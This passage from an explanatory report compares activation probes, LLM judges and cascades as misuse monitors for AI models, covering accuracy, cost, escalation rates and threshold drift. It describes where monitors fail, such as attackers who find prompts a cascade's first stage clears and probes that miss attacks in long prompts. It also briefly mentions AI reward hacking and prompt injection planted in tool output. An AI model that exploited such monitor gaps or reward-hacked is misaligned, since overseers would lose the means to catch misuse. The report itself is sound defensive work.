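| Rolling-means probe, single-maximum version | 0.5% | 12.8% | 22.0% | 2.50% |
| Rolling-means probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 11.4% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

The single-maximum version is trained as a rolling-means probe, but in use it takes each head's highest single-token score instead of the score of the best window. Kramár and colleagues write that it "outperforms all LLMs", but it ranks behind both Flash and Pro in their results. They chose the ordinary rolling-means probe for further work because the single-maximum version's results varied much more between training runs.

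The differences among the top performers are small, and the researchers warn that most of the error bars overlap. The results therefore support the claim that a good probe can rival Flash and Pro, but not any particular ranking among them. The evidence that better probe designs beat linear ones is much stronger, since the rolling-means probe came out ahead every time the researchers resampled the 100 training runs of each design. That resampling accounts for variation between training runs, but not for variation due to the choice of test prompts. The researchers put the probes' cost at less than a ten-thousandth of the language models'.

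The language models may also have performed better with a different setup. Each gave a plain verdict with no score, so the researchers couldn't adjust its threshold as they did for the probes. Pro missed more attacks than Flash and flagged less harmless traffic, perhaps only because it was more reluctant to call something an attack. The researchers also set Pro to do the minimum amount of reasoning, and more might have helped. However, they tried eight other prompts and found no significant improvement.

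### How weights and test sets change the order

The published errors don't follow from the stated weights of 50, 5 and 2, which give Flash an error of 3.14% rather than the published 2.04%. Lowering the weight on attacks from 5 to 2 gives the published figure for Flash and reproduces the other errors to within rounding. The description or the calculation probably contains a mistake, and it affects the ranking. The next table recalculates the errors from the published individual error rates.

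| Monitor | Published error (attacks weighted 2) | Stated weights (attacks weighted 5) | All nine sets weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 3.14% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 4.14% | 12.8% |
| Rolling-means probe, single-maximum version | 2.50% | 3.55% | 9.4% |
| Rolling-means probe | 2.64% | 4.24% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 6.65% | 20.9% |
| Linear probe, mean | 6.18% | 12.31% | 35.0% |

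With the stated weights, Pro falls behind the single-maximum probe. With equal weights, that probe also beats Flash, and the claim that it outperforms all the language models holds. Equal weights would be strange for a service whose traffic is nearly all harmless, but a developer who serves mostly security professionals might reasonably give their questions a weight above 2. Flash-Lite and the mean probe come last under all three schemes, so those two results are fairly robust.

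The choice of test sets matters just as much. An ordinary attention probe has a published error of 3.53%, compared with 2.64% for the rolling-means probe, mainly because the attention probe misses most attacks in very long prompts. If the two long-prompt sets are left out and the weights used to calculate the published errors stay the same, the error is about 3.6% for the attention probe and 3.7% for the rolling-means probe. On this evidence, a company whose users send only short messages would have no reason to prefer the rolling-means probe.

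### Probes and judges on agent sessions

The largest of these comparisons concerns agents. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and condenses a token's 5,120 activations at one layer into 64 features. A small recurrent network then combines these features with a running summary of the session so far, so each token's score can depend on much earlier events.

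An LLM judge divided each session into passages, such as a request or a tool call with the reasoning behind it, and labelled them using a series of questions about the company's policy. The researchers trained the probe on more than a million of these passages. They compared it with three general models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model received the same policy and scored each passage from 0 to 100 in a single call. The researchers set every monitor's threshold to flag at most about 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set, then tested the monitors on 6,282 sessions.

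| Monitor | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The probe leads Kimi K3 by 20 percentage points for passages and 1.5 for sessions. Harmful sessions in the test contained nearly nine harmful passages on average, and a monitor catches a session if it flags any passage in it, so Kimi K3 could miss many passages and still find most of the sessions. For a developer who reviews sessions afterwards and suspends accounts, the two monitors are nearly equal. A developer who wants to stop an agent partway through has more reason to prefer the probe.

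Some of the probe's lead on passages comes from flagging more passages overall, including harmless ones. But the probe stayed ahead when the researchers compared the monitors across all false positive rates up to 10%. It scored 0.88 and Kimi K3 scored 0.78, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

The probe would be in time less often than even the 94.1% suggests, because its first alert came after the first harmful passage in 28% of harmful sessions and never came in another 6%.

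The choice between sessions and passages also affects how to train a probe. The researchers trained the same design twice, once with a label for each passage and once with one label per session. Passage labels were much better for finding harmful requests (0.90 against 0.64 on the same measure), while session labels were slightly better for finding harmful sessions (0.96 against 0.95).

The choice of threshold can also change which model catches more harmful sessions. At the 5% setting, Kimi K3 caught slightly more than GLM-5.3 Flash. At a stricter setting, meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, GLM caught 73% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 65%. This may be partly because the models give whole-number scores, so many passages tie and the developer can't set the threshold precisely. On the validation set, Kimi K3 flagged 23 harmless sessions at this setting, while the probe flagged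 38.

On single requests, the general models did better at low false positive rates. The researchers used 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval, a Meta benchmark. The probe had the highest ordinary AUROC, at 0.962, but all three general models beat it on false positive rates below 10%. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 79% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 76% and flagged 2.9%. A developer who needed few false alarms would probably pick a general model despite the probe's higher AUROC.

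The general models also did better on a set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The probe flagged 0.56% of them, or about 18 sessions, and Kimi K3 flagged one. The two tasks weren't quite the same, because the general models judged each session as a whole while the probe scored every token and so had many more chances to be wrong. The probe's false alarm rate varied a lot with the source of the data. At one fixed threshold, it flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic sessions, 6.9% of those from real deployments and about 19% of those from a security testing company, though the last figure is very uncertain.

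The main test gives the probe an advantage that a real deployment might not. The same labelling process produced the probe's training labels and the test labels, so the probe could learn patterns in the labelling, including mistakes, while the general models had only the written policy. However, some of the probe's correct alarms may have been counted as false because passages were mislabelled. When the researchers read passages from harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless, many appeared to contain harmful content.

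### From operations to money

The Reflection AI study is especially useful for estimating compute because it measured a running service as well as counting operations. The probe needs about 688,000 operations per token, or about 0.0015% of what Beam needs. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would need about 300,000 times as many operations as the probe even if it read each token only once. In the test, it reread much of the text because it judged each passage together with everything before it. The researchers assumed caching would avoid processing 85% of that input.

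The measured overhead was far larger than 0.0015%. With 64 users at once, running the probe on one of the four chips that served Beam cut throughput by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The server held each token back until the probe had scored it, which causes delays that a count of operations leaves out. Moving the probe to a fifth chip reduced the throughput loss to 0.6%, but throughput per chip fell by about 20% because five chips were doing slightly less work than four had done before. Sharing a chip therefore gives more throughput for the same hardware, unless the extra chip can serve several copies of the model.

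Published prices in dollars are rare. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reportedly put the cost of monitoring Kimi K3 for cyberattacks in October 2026 at $185, $5,420 or about $200,000 per million exchanges, depending on the monitor. Goodfire gains if the alternatives to its probes look expensive. The top price is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the exchanges were. At the chip prices used earlier, a judge the size of Kimi K3 could read a million exchanges of 2,000 tokens for about $870. A price of $200,000 would require exchanges more than 200 times as long, a lot of written reasoning, or a markup for an API provider's profit.

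Even so, the range spans a factor of about 1,100, far less than the factor of a million in McKenzie and colleagues' operation counts. That would make sense if moving and storing data and running the servers cost much more than a probe's arithmetic.

Goodfire has published other comparisons that favour probes. *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* reports that probes found personal information in English and Japanese messages about as well as LLM judges did, at much lower cost. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that caught some cases of reward hacking (meeting the letter of a task by cheating) that judges reading the model's reasoning had missed. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. When reward hacking is that common, false alarms can't outnumber correct ones by much, so a probe that works well on these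 runs could still be unusable against rare misuse.

The next table lists what each of the main comparisons counted as cost.

| Study | Alternatives to the probe | What it counted as cost |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Medium-sized language models, prompted or fine-tuned | Added computation, with activations free |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | Smaller models from the same family; a retrained final layer | Operations as a percentage of the monitored model's, partly illustrative |
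| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Separate trained classifiers | Operations per token, worked out for an example model |
| Kramár and colleagues | Three prompted Gemini models | Estimated cost of running each monitor, with Pro's reasoning free |
| Alfano and colleagues | Three prompted general models | Estimated operations per session; for the probe, also measured throughput and delay |
| Goodfire, on Kimi K3 | Monitors at three price levels | Dollars per million exchanges |

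Operation counts also exclude the cost of having people review alarms. In the Google test, the rolling-means probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and Flash flagged 0.3%, a difference of 4,000 false alarms per million prompts. If a person spent five minutes on each at $50 an hour, the extra alarms would cost about $17,000. By the earlier estimate, a judge with 400 billion parameters could process a million exchanges for $3,300. A probe that uses a ten-thousandth of the judge's computation could therefore be more expensive if people had to check every alarm.

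## Cascades of cheap and expensive monitors

A more expensive monitor can check a cheap monitor's alarms first, so that people don't have to read them all. For every million ordinary prompts, the rolling-means probe raises 7,000 false alarms, which a judge with 400 billion parameters could read for about $23.

In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes part of it to a second stage that uses more. The share passed on is called the escalation rate. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 paper by Paul Viola and Michael Jones on finding objects in images. Most of an image doesn't contain the object, so a quick test can reject nearly all of it and leave the slower tests for the doubtful parts. Traffic to a language model is similar, since nearly all of it is harmless.

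### The cost formula

Suppose the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second stage costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a fraction f of the traffic. For n exchanges, the developer pays n × c₁ for the first stage and f × n × c₂ for the second. Dividing by n gives

cost per exchange = c₁ + f × c₂

The cascade uses less compute than running the second stage on everything only if c₁ is below (1 − f) × c₂. A first stage that uses half as much compute as the second must therefore clear more than half the traffic to save compute overall.

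When harm is rare, the fraction of exchanges escalated, f, is almost the same as the first stage's false positive rate. If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a first stage that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5.5% of the rest escalates about 55,090 exchanges, of which only 95 are harmful. In their 2025 study of probes and retrained layers, Cunningham and colleagues used the same cost formula and, for this reason, counted only harmless examples in f.

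That study also tested cascades, with a classifier as large as the monitored model as the second stage. Using either the moving-average probe or the single retrained layer as the first stage cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The retrained layer generally did better, but the probe was better when the budget was below 5% of the large classifier's compute, because it left more of the budget for the second stage. By the formula and the study's assumed compute figures, a 5% budget is enough to escalate 4.9% of traffic with the probe, which uses 0.1%, but only 0.75% with the retrained layer, which uses 4.25%.

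A cascade also limits delay, since only escalated exchanges wait for the second stage. If the second stage takes 300 milliseconds and 5.5% of exchanges go to it, the average added wait is about 17 milliseconds, although the affected users still wait the full 300.

### What a cascade can catch

In a simple cascade, the system flags an exchange only if both stages do. If the first stage misses a harmful exchange, the second stage never checks it. Suppose the first stage catches 95 of 100 harmful exchanges, and the second would catch 90 of the same 100 if it checked them all. The cascade then catches between 85 and 90, depending on how many exchanges both stages would miss. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise the total above 95.

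Developers therefore set the first stage's threshold low. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues chose a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal testing. They set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the same rate they used for a stand-alone classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because, as Anthropic points out, sending a harmless request to the second stage doesn't itself cause a refusal.

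Requiring both stages to agree also reduces false alarms. If the first stage flags 5.5% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 0.1%, and their errors are independent, the cascade flags only 0.0055%, or 55 in a million. In practice the reduction will be smaller, because both stages may well flag the same harmless exchanges, such as a question about nerve agents in a history essay. Any reduction lets the developer lower the second stage's threshold and catch more harmful exchanges.

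Some cascades in the 2025 study slightly outperformed their own second stage run on every input. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the two stages made different errors, so a lenient first stage removed many more false alarms than correct alarms. They warn that the gain might disappear against attackers who look for prompts that the first stage reliably clears. A strict first stage can also make a cascade worse than the first stage alone, because the cascade treats everything below the first stage's threshold as harmless.

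### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems. The table gives compute relative to the older pair of input and output classifiers, which is set to 100.

| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
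| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The switch to a single exchange classifier raised compute by half, and the next system brought the figure down to 27.8, a 5.4-fold reduction. Its second stage was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and its first stage was an internal Anthropic model about a third as large and as costly to run. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

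1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433 units, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

By this calculation, the cascade uses only 2.3 times less compute than running its second stage on everything. Much of the 5.4-fold reduction came from replacing the old exchange classifier with a newer one, which alone cut compute threefold. The researchers take this as evidence that improvements to the serving software matter too.

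The two factors multiply to 6.9, not 5.4. If the newer classifier cut compute by a factor of 3, the cascade cut it by only 1.8. If the cascade cut it by 2.3, the newer classifier also cut it by about 2.3. Escalated exchanges may have been longer than average, so the second stage would use more compute than the formula assumes, but then the 77% would be too high. In each case, the newer classifier reduced compute by at least as much as the cascade did.

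In the last system, the first stage is a linear probe on the monitored model's own activations, which uses so little compute that c₁ is effectively zero. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5, so the total compute is 0.055 units. Dividing 0.433 by 0.055 gives 7.9, in line with the reported eightfold reduction and with the fall from 27.8 to 3.5. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the reduction is about 43-fold, which the paper rounds to 40.

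Nearly nine-tenths of that last reduction comes from removing the compute used by the first stage, and the rest from escalating less. With the old first stage, halving the escalation rate from 10% to 5% would have saved only 12% of the total compute. With a probe as the first stage, the second stage uses almost all the compute, so halving the escalation rate nearly halves the total.

Anthropic describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the original 2025 system. The rebuilt version of that system in the table refused 0.073%, so the final system's rate is about a third lower. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. These rates come from different periods and monitored models, so the small differences may not mean much. Human attackers found serious weaknesses at a lower rate in the final system than in the other three.

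Out of a million exchanges, the final system escalates about 55,000 to the second stage and refuses 500. The second stage therefore clears more than 99% of the exchanges it receives.

A first stage can also look for a topic instead of an attack. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier checks whether content relates to biology and passes only that content to monitoring that uses more compute. Detecting a topic is simpler than spotting a disguised attack, but the filter also has to escalate harmless questions, such as a student's homework question on cell division. If 3% of a service's traffic concerned biology, even a perfect topic filter would send 3% of traffic to the second stage.

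### Averaging the two scores

When the probe escalates an exchange, Anthropic's final system doesn't leave the verdict to the text classifier alone. It combines both scores, before the sigmoid function converts them into probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In an invented example with a threshold of 0, the probe gives an exchange +4 and the classifier gives it −1. The classifier would clear the exchange on its own, but the combined score is +1.75, so the system flags it. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −4, the combined score is −0.7 and the system clears the exchange. Averaging adds almost no compute because the probe's score is already available.

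Averaging helps most when the two monitors make different mistakes. If both scores have random errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the error in their plain average has a typical size of

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging reduces the error by only 2.5% when the correlation is 0.9, compared with 13% when it is 0.5 and 29% when there is no correlation.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of the probe, the Haiku 4.5 classifier and a text classifier a third the size of the Haiku one on the 7,000 attack exchanges used to test the probe. The probe's ranking of the exchanges agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller text classifier's did, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. This is plausible because both text classifiers have to process the text from scratch, while the probe uses what the monitored model has already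 computed.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, although it used much more compute. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which makes every combination look a little better than it would on new attacks. But equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the choice of weights probably matters little.

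On the same test data, a cascade with averaged scores beat the Haiku classifier running on everything, with about a hundredth of the compute. Since the probe uses almost no compute, that implies an escalation rate of around 1%. In production the rate was 5.5%, which reduces compute about 18-fold. A developer planning a budget should use the production figure.

Averaging doesn't remove the basic limit of a cascade. The classifier's score can only change the verdict on exchanges that the probe has escalated.

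### Escalating suspicious cases or uncertain ones

Anthropic's system escalates every exchange that the probe scores above a single threshold, including the highest-scoring ones. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and immediately flags those that score above the upper one. A language model classifies only the prompts in between, where the probe is uncertain.

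With two thresholds, the cascade flags any prompt the probe scores above the upper one, without sending it to the language model. This can include harmful prompts that the language model would have missed, so the cascade can catch more than the language model does on its own. But harmless prompts with very high scores are also flagged without a second check.

When misuse is rare, the upper threshold saves hardly any compute. Suppose a probe would escalate 55,000 exchanges in a million under Anthropic's rule, and that 600 of them, including 60 harmful ones, score above the upper threshold. Flagging those 600 without sending them to the second stage reduces that stage's work by about 1% and leaves 540 harmless exchanges flagged without a check. This makes sense only if the probe classifies its highest-scoring exchanges more accurately than the language model does.

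Kramár and colleagues found some evidence that deferring a probe's uncertain cases to a language model reduces error. When they ran the rolling-means probe before Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best setting deferred 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe (2.64%) or Flash (2.04%) alone. Deferring a random 8% would have given an error of about 2.6%, so the gain comes from deferring the prompts that the probe is likely to get wrong.

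The reported cost of a cascade that beats Flash is roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. The formula gives a smaller saving, because deferring 8% of prompts should cost at least 8%, or about one-twelfth, as much as running Flash on all of them. The difference may arise because the deferred prompts were much shorter than average, since the test data included prompts of around 900,000 tokens. The one-fiftieth figure may also describe a different setting that defers fewer prompts and still beats Flash. An appendix gives the deferral rate at the best setting as about 3%, not 8%, which may also explain the difference. A developer with prompts of similar length could expect a saving between twelvefold and fiftyfold.

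The accuracy gain is less certain than the saving because the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers also used the test results to pick the best amount of deferral, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

Past the best setting, deferring more prompts to the second stage increased the error as well as the cost. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

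To choose the two thresholds, a developer can start by deferring every labelled prompt in a validation set, then return prompts to the probe step by step. The probe classifies the returned prompts with the lowest scores as harmless and those with the highest scores as harmful. At each step, the developer takes prompts from whichever end adds less error per call saved. This allows the uncertain band to be lopsided, which usually works better than centring it on a single threshold.

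Some compute budgets fall between two settings. Suppose, with invented figures, that one pair of thresholds uses 2% of Flash's compute with an error of 2.4%, and another uses 8% with an error of 2.0%. Using each for a random half of the prompts would take 5% and give an error of 2.2%. Kramár and colleagues note that random choices give attackers a reason to keep resubmitting a blocked prompt. The setting with the lowest error doesn't require random choices.

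### Adding computation one term at a time

A cascade can use a single model. The truncated polynomial classifier in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) extends a linear probe with further terms and computes each one only if the answer is still unclear.

The probe first averages the activations over all tokens in the prompt to get a single list, z. Its first term is an ordinary linear probe. The second depends on products of two activations, the third on products of three, and so on:

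score = b + w·z + Σ λ₂ (u₂·z)² + Σ λ₃ (u₃·z)³ + …

Here w·z is the linear probe's weighted sum. Each u is another list of learned weights, each λ is a learned number, and each sum covers 64 pairs of u and λ. The products let the probe learn that two activations matter only in combination, which a linear probe can't do because it adds up each activation's contribution separately. At Gemma 3 27B's width of 5,376, learning a separate weight for every combination would take 29 million weights for pairs alone. The compact form needs about 344,000 per term.

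After each term, the probe converts the running score into a probability and stops if the result is clear enough. With a cut-off of 10%, it stops below 10% or above 90% (scores below −2.2 or above +2.2). If the linear term gives +1.0, the probability is 73% and the probe computes the next term. If that term adds 1.5, the probability rises to 92% and the probe stops. Like the cascade of Kramár and colleagues, this uses extra computation on uncertain cases.

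Ordinary training would optimize only the complete polynomial, so evaluating just its first few terms could give poor results. Oldfield and colleagues instead train the linear probe first, freeze it, train the second term to improve on it, and repeat this for each later term. Every shortened version is then a usable classifier, and a developer can add terms later without changing the earlier ones.

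They tested versions with five terms on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to get past safeguards. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. The neural network in the comparison has about as many parameters as the polynomial.

| Monitored model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Five-term polynomial |
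|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. With about 1,700 test prompts, differences this small could easily be due to the choice of prompts. The gains were larger for some kinds of harm, reaching almost 10 points of accuracy on requests for private information about individuals and on social stereotypes. Adding terms didn't always help, and scores levelled off in trials with up to ten terms.

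The results on unfamiliar data are more encouraging. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the linear probe caught 78.7% of toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the others. The polynomial caught 82.2% and wrongly flagged 8.0%. Some of these false alarms occur because WildGuardMix labels as harmful some sexual and violent content that ToxicChat permits.

When the probe was allowed to stop early, it often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than a linear probe. For Gemma 3 27B, the full polynomial has 1.38 million parameters and the linear probe has 5,377. Stopping early still saves little computation overall, because the full polynomial needs only about 2.8 million operations for a whole prompt. Averaging the activations of a 2,000-token prompt takes about 11 million operations, and the monitored model needs 54 billion for a single token.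 Even if the full polynomial ran after every token, it would add only about 0.005% to the model's computation.

Early stopping could therefore matter to a developer who runs thousands of such probes at once, but it saves almost no compute for a single probe. Like the mean probe, the design is also weak on very long prompts, and the later terms can't correct this because they use the same diluted average. Oldfield and colleagues suggest adding a language model as a last stage, which could catch more but would bring back most of the computation.

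### What the second stage costs in money

In a cascade that starts with a probe, nearly all the money goes on the second stage. At the reported prices for monitoring Kimi K3, a probe costs $185 per million exchanges and the most expensive monitor about $200,000. If the probe wrongly escalates 5.5% of traffic, as the rate in Anthropic's system would suggest, the second stage costs

0.055 × $200,000 = $11,000

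per million exchanges, about 60 times as much as the probe. To bring the second stage's cost down to the probe's, the developer would have to escalate less than 0.1% of traffic, and at that rate the probe would probably miss many more harmful exchanges.

A cheaper second stage saves far more than a cheaper probe could. The middle-priced monitor costs $5,420 per million, so reviewing 5.5% of traffic with it costs about $300. If the developer added a third stage, in which the most expensive monitor reviewed a tenth of that traffic, the total would be $185 + $298 + $1,100, or about $1,600. But both earlier stages would then have to flag a harmful exchange before it reached the best monitor.

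This calculation treats sessions and exchanges alike, though their costs can differ greatly. The 5.5% comes from Anthropic's production traffic, while the $200,000 would make more sense for long agent sessions than for short chats. An escalation rate for exchanges doesn't carry over to sessions. If each harmless exchange had an independent 5.5% chance of setting off the probe, 68% of sessions with 20 exchanges would contain at least one escalation. False alarms cluster in particular sessions, so the actual share would be lower but could still be far above 5.5%.

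How much the second stage reads at each escalation matters as well. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets out the cost of monitoring a session as

cost = input price × tokens read over all checks + output price × tokens written over all checks

with the written tokens multiplied by the number of votes if the judge assesses each case several times.

In an agent session of 200 tool calls that add 1,000 tokens each, a judge that rereads the whole session before every call reads about 20 million tokens. If a probe escalates only 5.5% of the calls, spread evenly through the session, the judge runs 11 times and reads about 1.1 million tokens, which is still more than five times the length of the session. The judge can avoid this rereading by keeping its cache between escalations, but the cache then takes up memory while the judge is idle.

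## Deciding which traffic gets the expensive check

A developer with a probe and a judge has to decide which exchanges to send to the judge. Judge calls and human reviewers are paid for from the same budget, so the developer has to decide at the same time how much to spend on human review.

Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*, set this up as an optimization problem. They call anything the developer does about a suspicious output an intervention, whether that means refusing it or paying someone to look at it. The aim is to

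maximize P(intervention | harmful)

subject to P(intervention) × its cost + Σ P(calling a monitor) × its cost ≤ budget

The sum runs over all the monitors. The budget is an average per output, and the researchers count only the compute used on harmless outputs, which make up nearly all the traffic.

### Likelihood ratios

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 exchanges are harmful and that a probe sorts the exchanges into three bands. (These numbers are invented.)

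| Probe score | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 100 | 37.5% | 59 |
| Middle | 30 | 800 | 3.6% | 3.7 |
| Low | 10 | 9,000 | 0.1% | 0.11 |

The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times as common that score is among harmful exchanges as among harmless ones. The high band contains 60% of the harmful exchanges and about 1% of the harmless ones, so its ratio is about 59.

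Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for any limit on the share of harmless cases flagged, no rule catches more harmful cases than flagging the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. The table shows why. A developer willing to flag 100 harmless exchanges would catch about four harmful ones by flagging exchanges from the middle band, or 60 by flagging exchanges from the high band.

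If the developer acts only on what the judge confirms, it should send exchanges to the judge in the same order, starting with the band that has the highest likelihood ratio, because that band has the largest share of harmful exchanges. With 500 calls, the judge should read all 160 high-scoring exchanges and 340 of the 830 in the middle band. It would then see all 60 harmful exchanges in the high band and about 12 of the 30 in the middle band, or about 72 in total. Choosing 500 exchanges at random would reach five on average.

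### Acting on high scores without a judge

The developer can instead act on high scores without calling the judge, as Kramár and colleagues do, and use the saved calls on the middle band. If the system refuses all 160 high-scoring exchanges and the judge reads 500 from the middle band, the number of harmful exchanges caught rises from 72 to 78, assuming the judge is always right. However, the system also wrongly refuses 100 exchanges, or about 17 for each extra harmful one caught.

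Whether acting directly on the high band is worthwhile depends on how much of the budget a wrongful intervention uses. Suppose each one uses as much as c judge calls, and that judging and wrongful interventions share a budget of 500 calls. Judging the high band uses 160 calls. Acting on it directly causes 100 wrongful interventions, which use the equivalent of 100c calls, so direct action is better only if c is below 1.6. If the judge misses 10% of the harmful exchanges it reads, the break-even point rises to about 3.4, because direct action avoids those misses in the high band.

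When the intervention is five minutes of human review, c is more than 1,200 for a 400-billion-parameter judge at the prices used earlier, so the judge should check high-scoring traffic before a human does. An automatic refusal costs the developer almost no money, so whether to use the judge first depends on how much weight the developer gives to annoyed users.

### Searching for the best plan

Real scores are continuous, and a developer may have several monitors. Hua and colleagues handle this by trying every plan on a grid:

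1. Pick a rule for calling monitors, such as "run the probe on everything, and call the judge when the probe's score is between a and b".
2. Work out what those calls cost on average for harmless outputs.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on interventions, starting with the highest likelihood ratios. Where the judge has run, the ratio takes both scores into account.
4. Record the share of harmful outputs caught, then repeat with other cut-offs and other orders of monitors, and keep the best plan.

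In one example, a judge call uses 1 unit, the probe uses a millionth of that, and the budget is 1 unit per output. The best plan calls the judge when the probe's score is between −0.01 and 2.18, as it is for 19.6% of harmless outputs. That leaves 0.804 units, enough to intervene on 4% of harmless outputs, and the plan catches 93.7% of the harmful ones. An intervention evidently uses about 20 units, so interventions take up four-fifths of the budget even though the system calls the judge about five times as often.

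The search is practical for two to four monitors, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of monitors. In a code review test, Hua and colleagues more than doubled the share of harmful outputs caught compared with a naive baseline. A team that already sends its highest-scoring traffic to a judge would gain less than one that samples at random.

The budget also holds only on average. If a new jailbreak spreads in one afternoon, far more traffic than planned may fall in the range sent to the judge, so the developer needs either spare capacity or a rule for what to drop.

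### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that a given score always means the same thing, that the developer knows what errors each monitor makes, that the base rate is stable, and that all harms are equally bad. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and the consequences are quite different for each.

Changing traffic is probably the most serious problem. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions planted in a tool's output try to hijack an agent. Thresholds meant to allow false alarms on at most 10% of cases produced them on 18.7% to 20%. If the test cases had resembled the ones used to set the threshold, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which covers agents' tool calls, reports that a threshold set under one condition and left unchanged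 led to a mean violation rate of 4.8% under another, and 60% in the worst case.

Suppose that 300 harmless exchanges in the invented example used to score low but now score high, perhaps because a university has started a security course. Reading the high band now takes 460 of the 500 calls, and the judge reaches 61 harmful exchanges instead of 72, which is a tolerable loss. But a system that refuses high scores without a judge would wrongly refuse 400 exchanges instead of 100. The judge therefore also protects against changes in traffic, which a search over fixed data can't take into account.

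Estimates of the monitors' errors are least reliable where examples are scarce. With few harmful examples, an estimated likelihood ratio can fall as the score rises, and the plan will then intervene on some moderately suspicious outputs before more suspicious ones. The fall may be real, or it may be noise. Hua and colleagues can smooth the estimates until such falls disappear, and in one example this lowered the share of harmful outputs caught only from 93.8% to 93.2%. That seems a small loss for a rule that is less likely to fail on new data.

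A good AUROC is not a substitute for measuring those error rates. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

A change in the base rate only slightly affects the share of harmful exchanges that the judge reaches, because likelihood ratios don't depend on it. If the number of harmful exchanges doubled to 200, spread over the bands in the same proportions, 500 judge calls would still reach 70% of them. If it fell to 10, they would reach 75%. Refusing high-band exchanges directly is more sensitive to the base rate. With 10 harmful exchanges, the high band would contain six of them and 100 harmless ones, or 17 wrongful refusals for each correct one, up from fewer than two.

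When harms differ in severity, the judge may need to check the middle band before the high band. The judge finds about ten times as many harmful exchanges per call in the high band as in the middle band. But if the high band is mostly petty fraud and the middle band includes requests for help with biological weapons, a middle-band case may well be more than ten times as bad, and the judge should start there. A developer can account for this by multiplying each exchange's probability of harm by a severity weight. It is probably easier to run a separate probe for each kind of harm and give the most serious kinds their own budget.

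### Auditing the traffic that nobody checks

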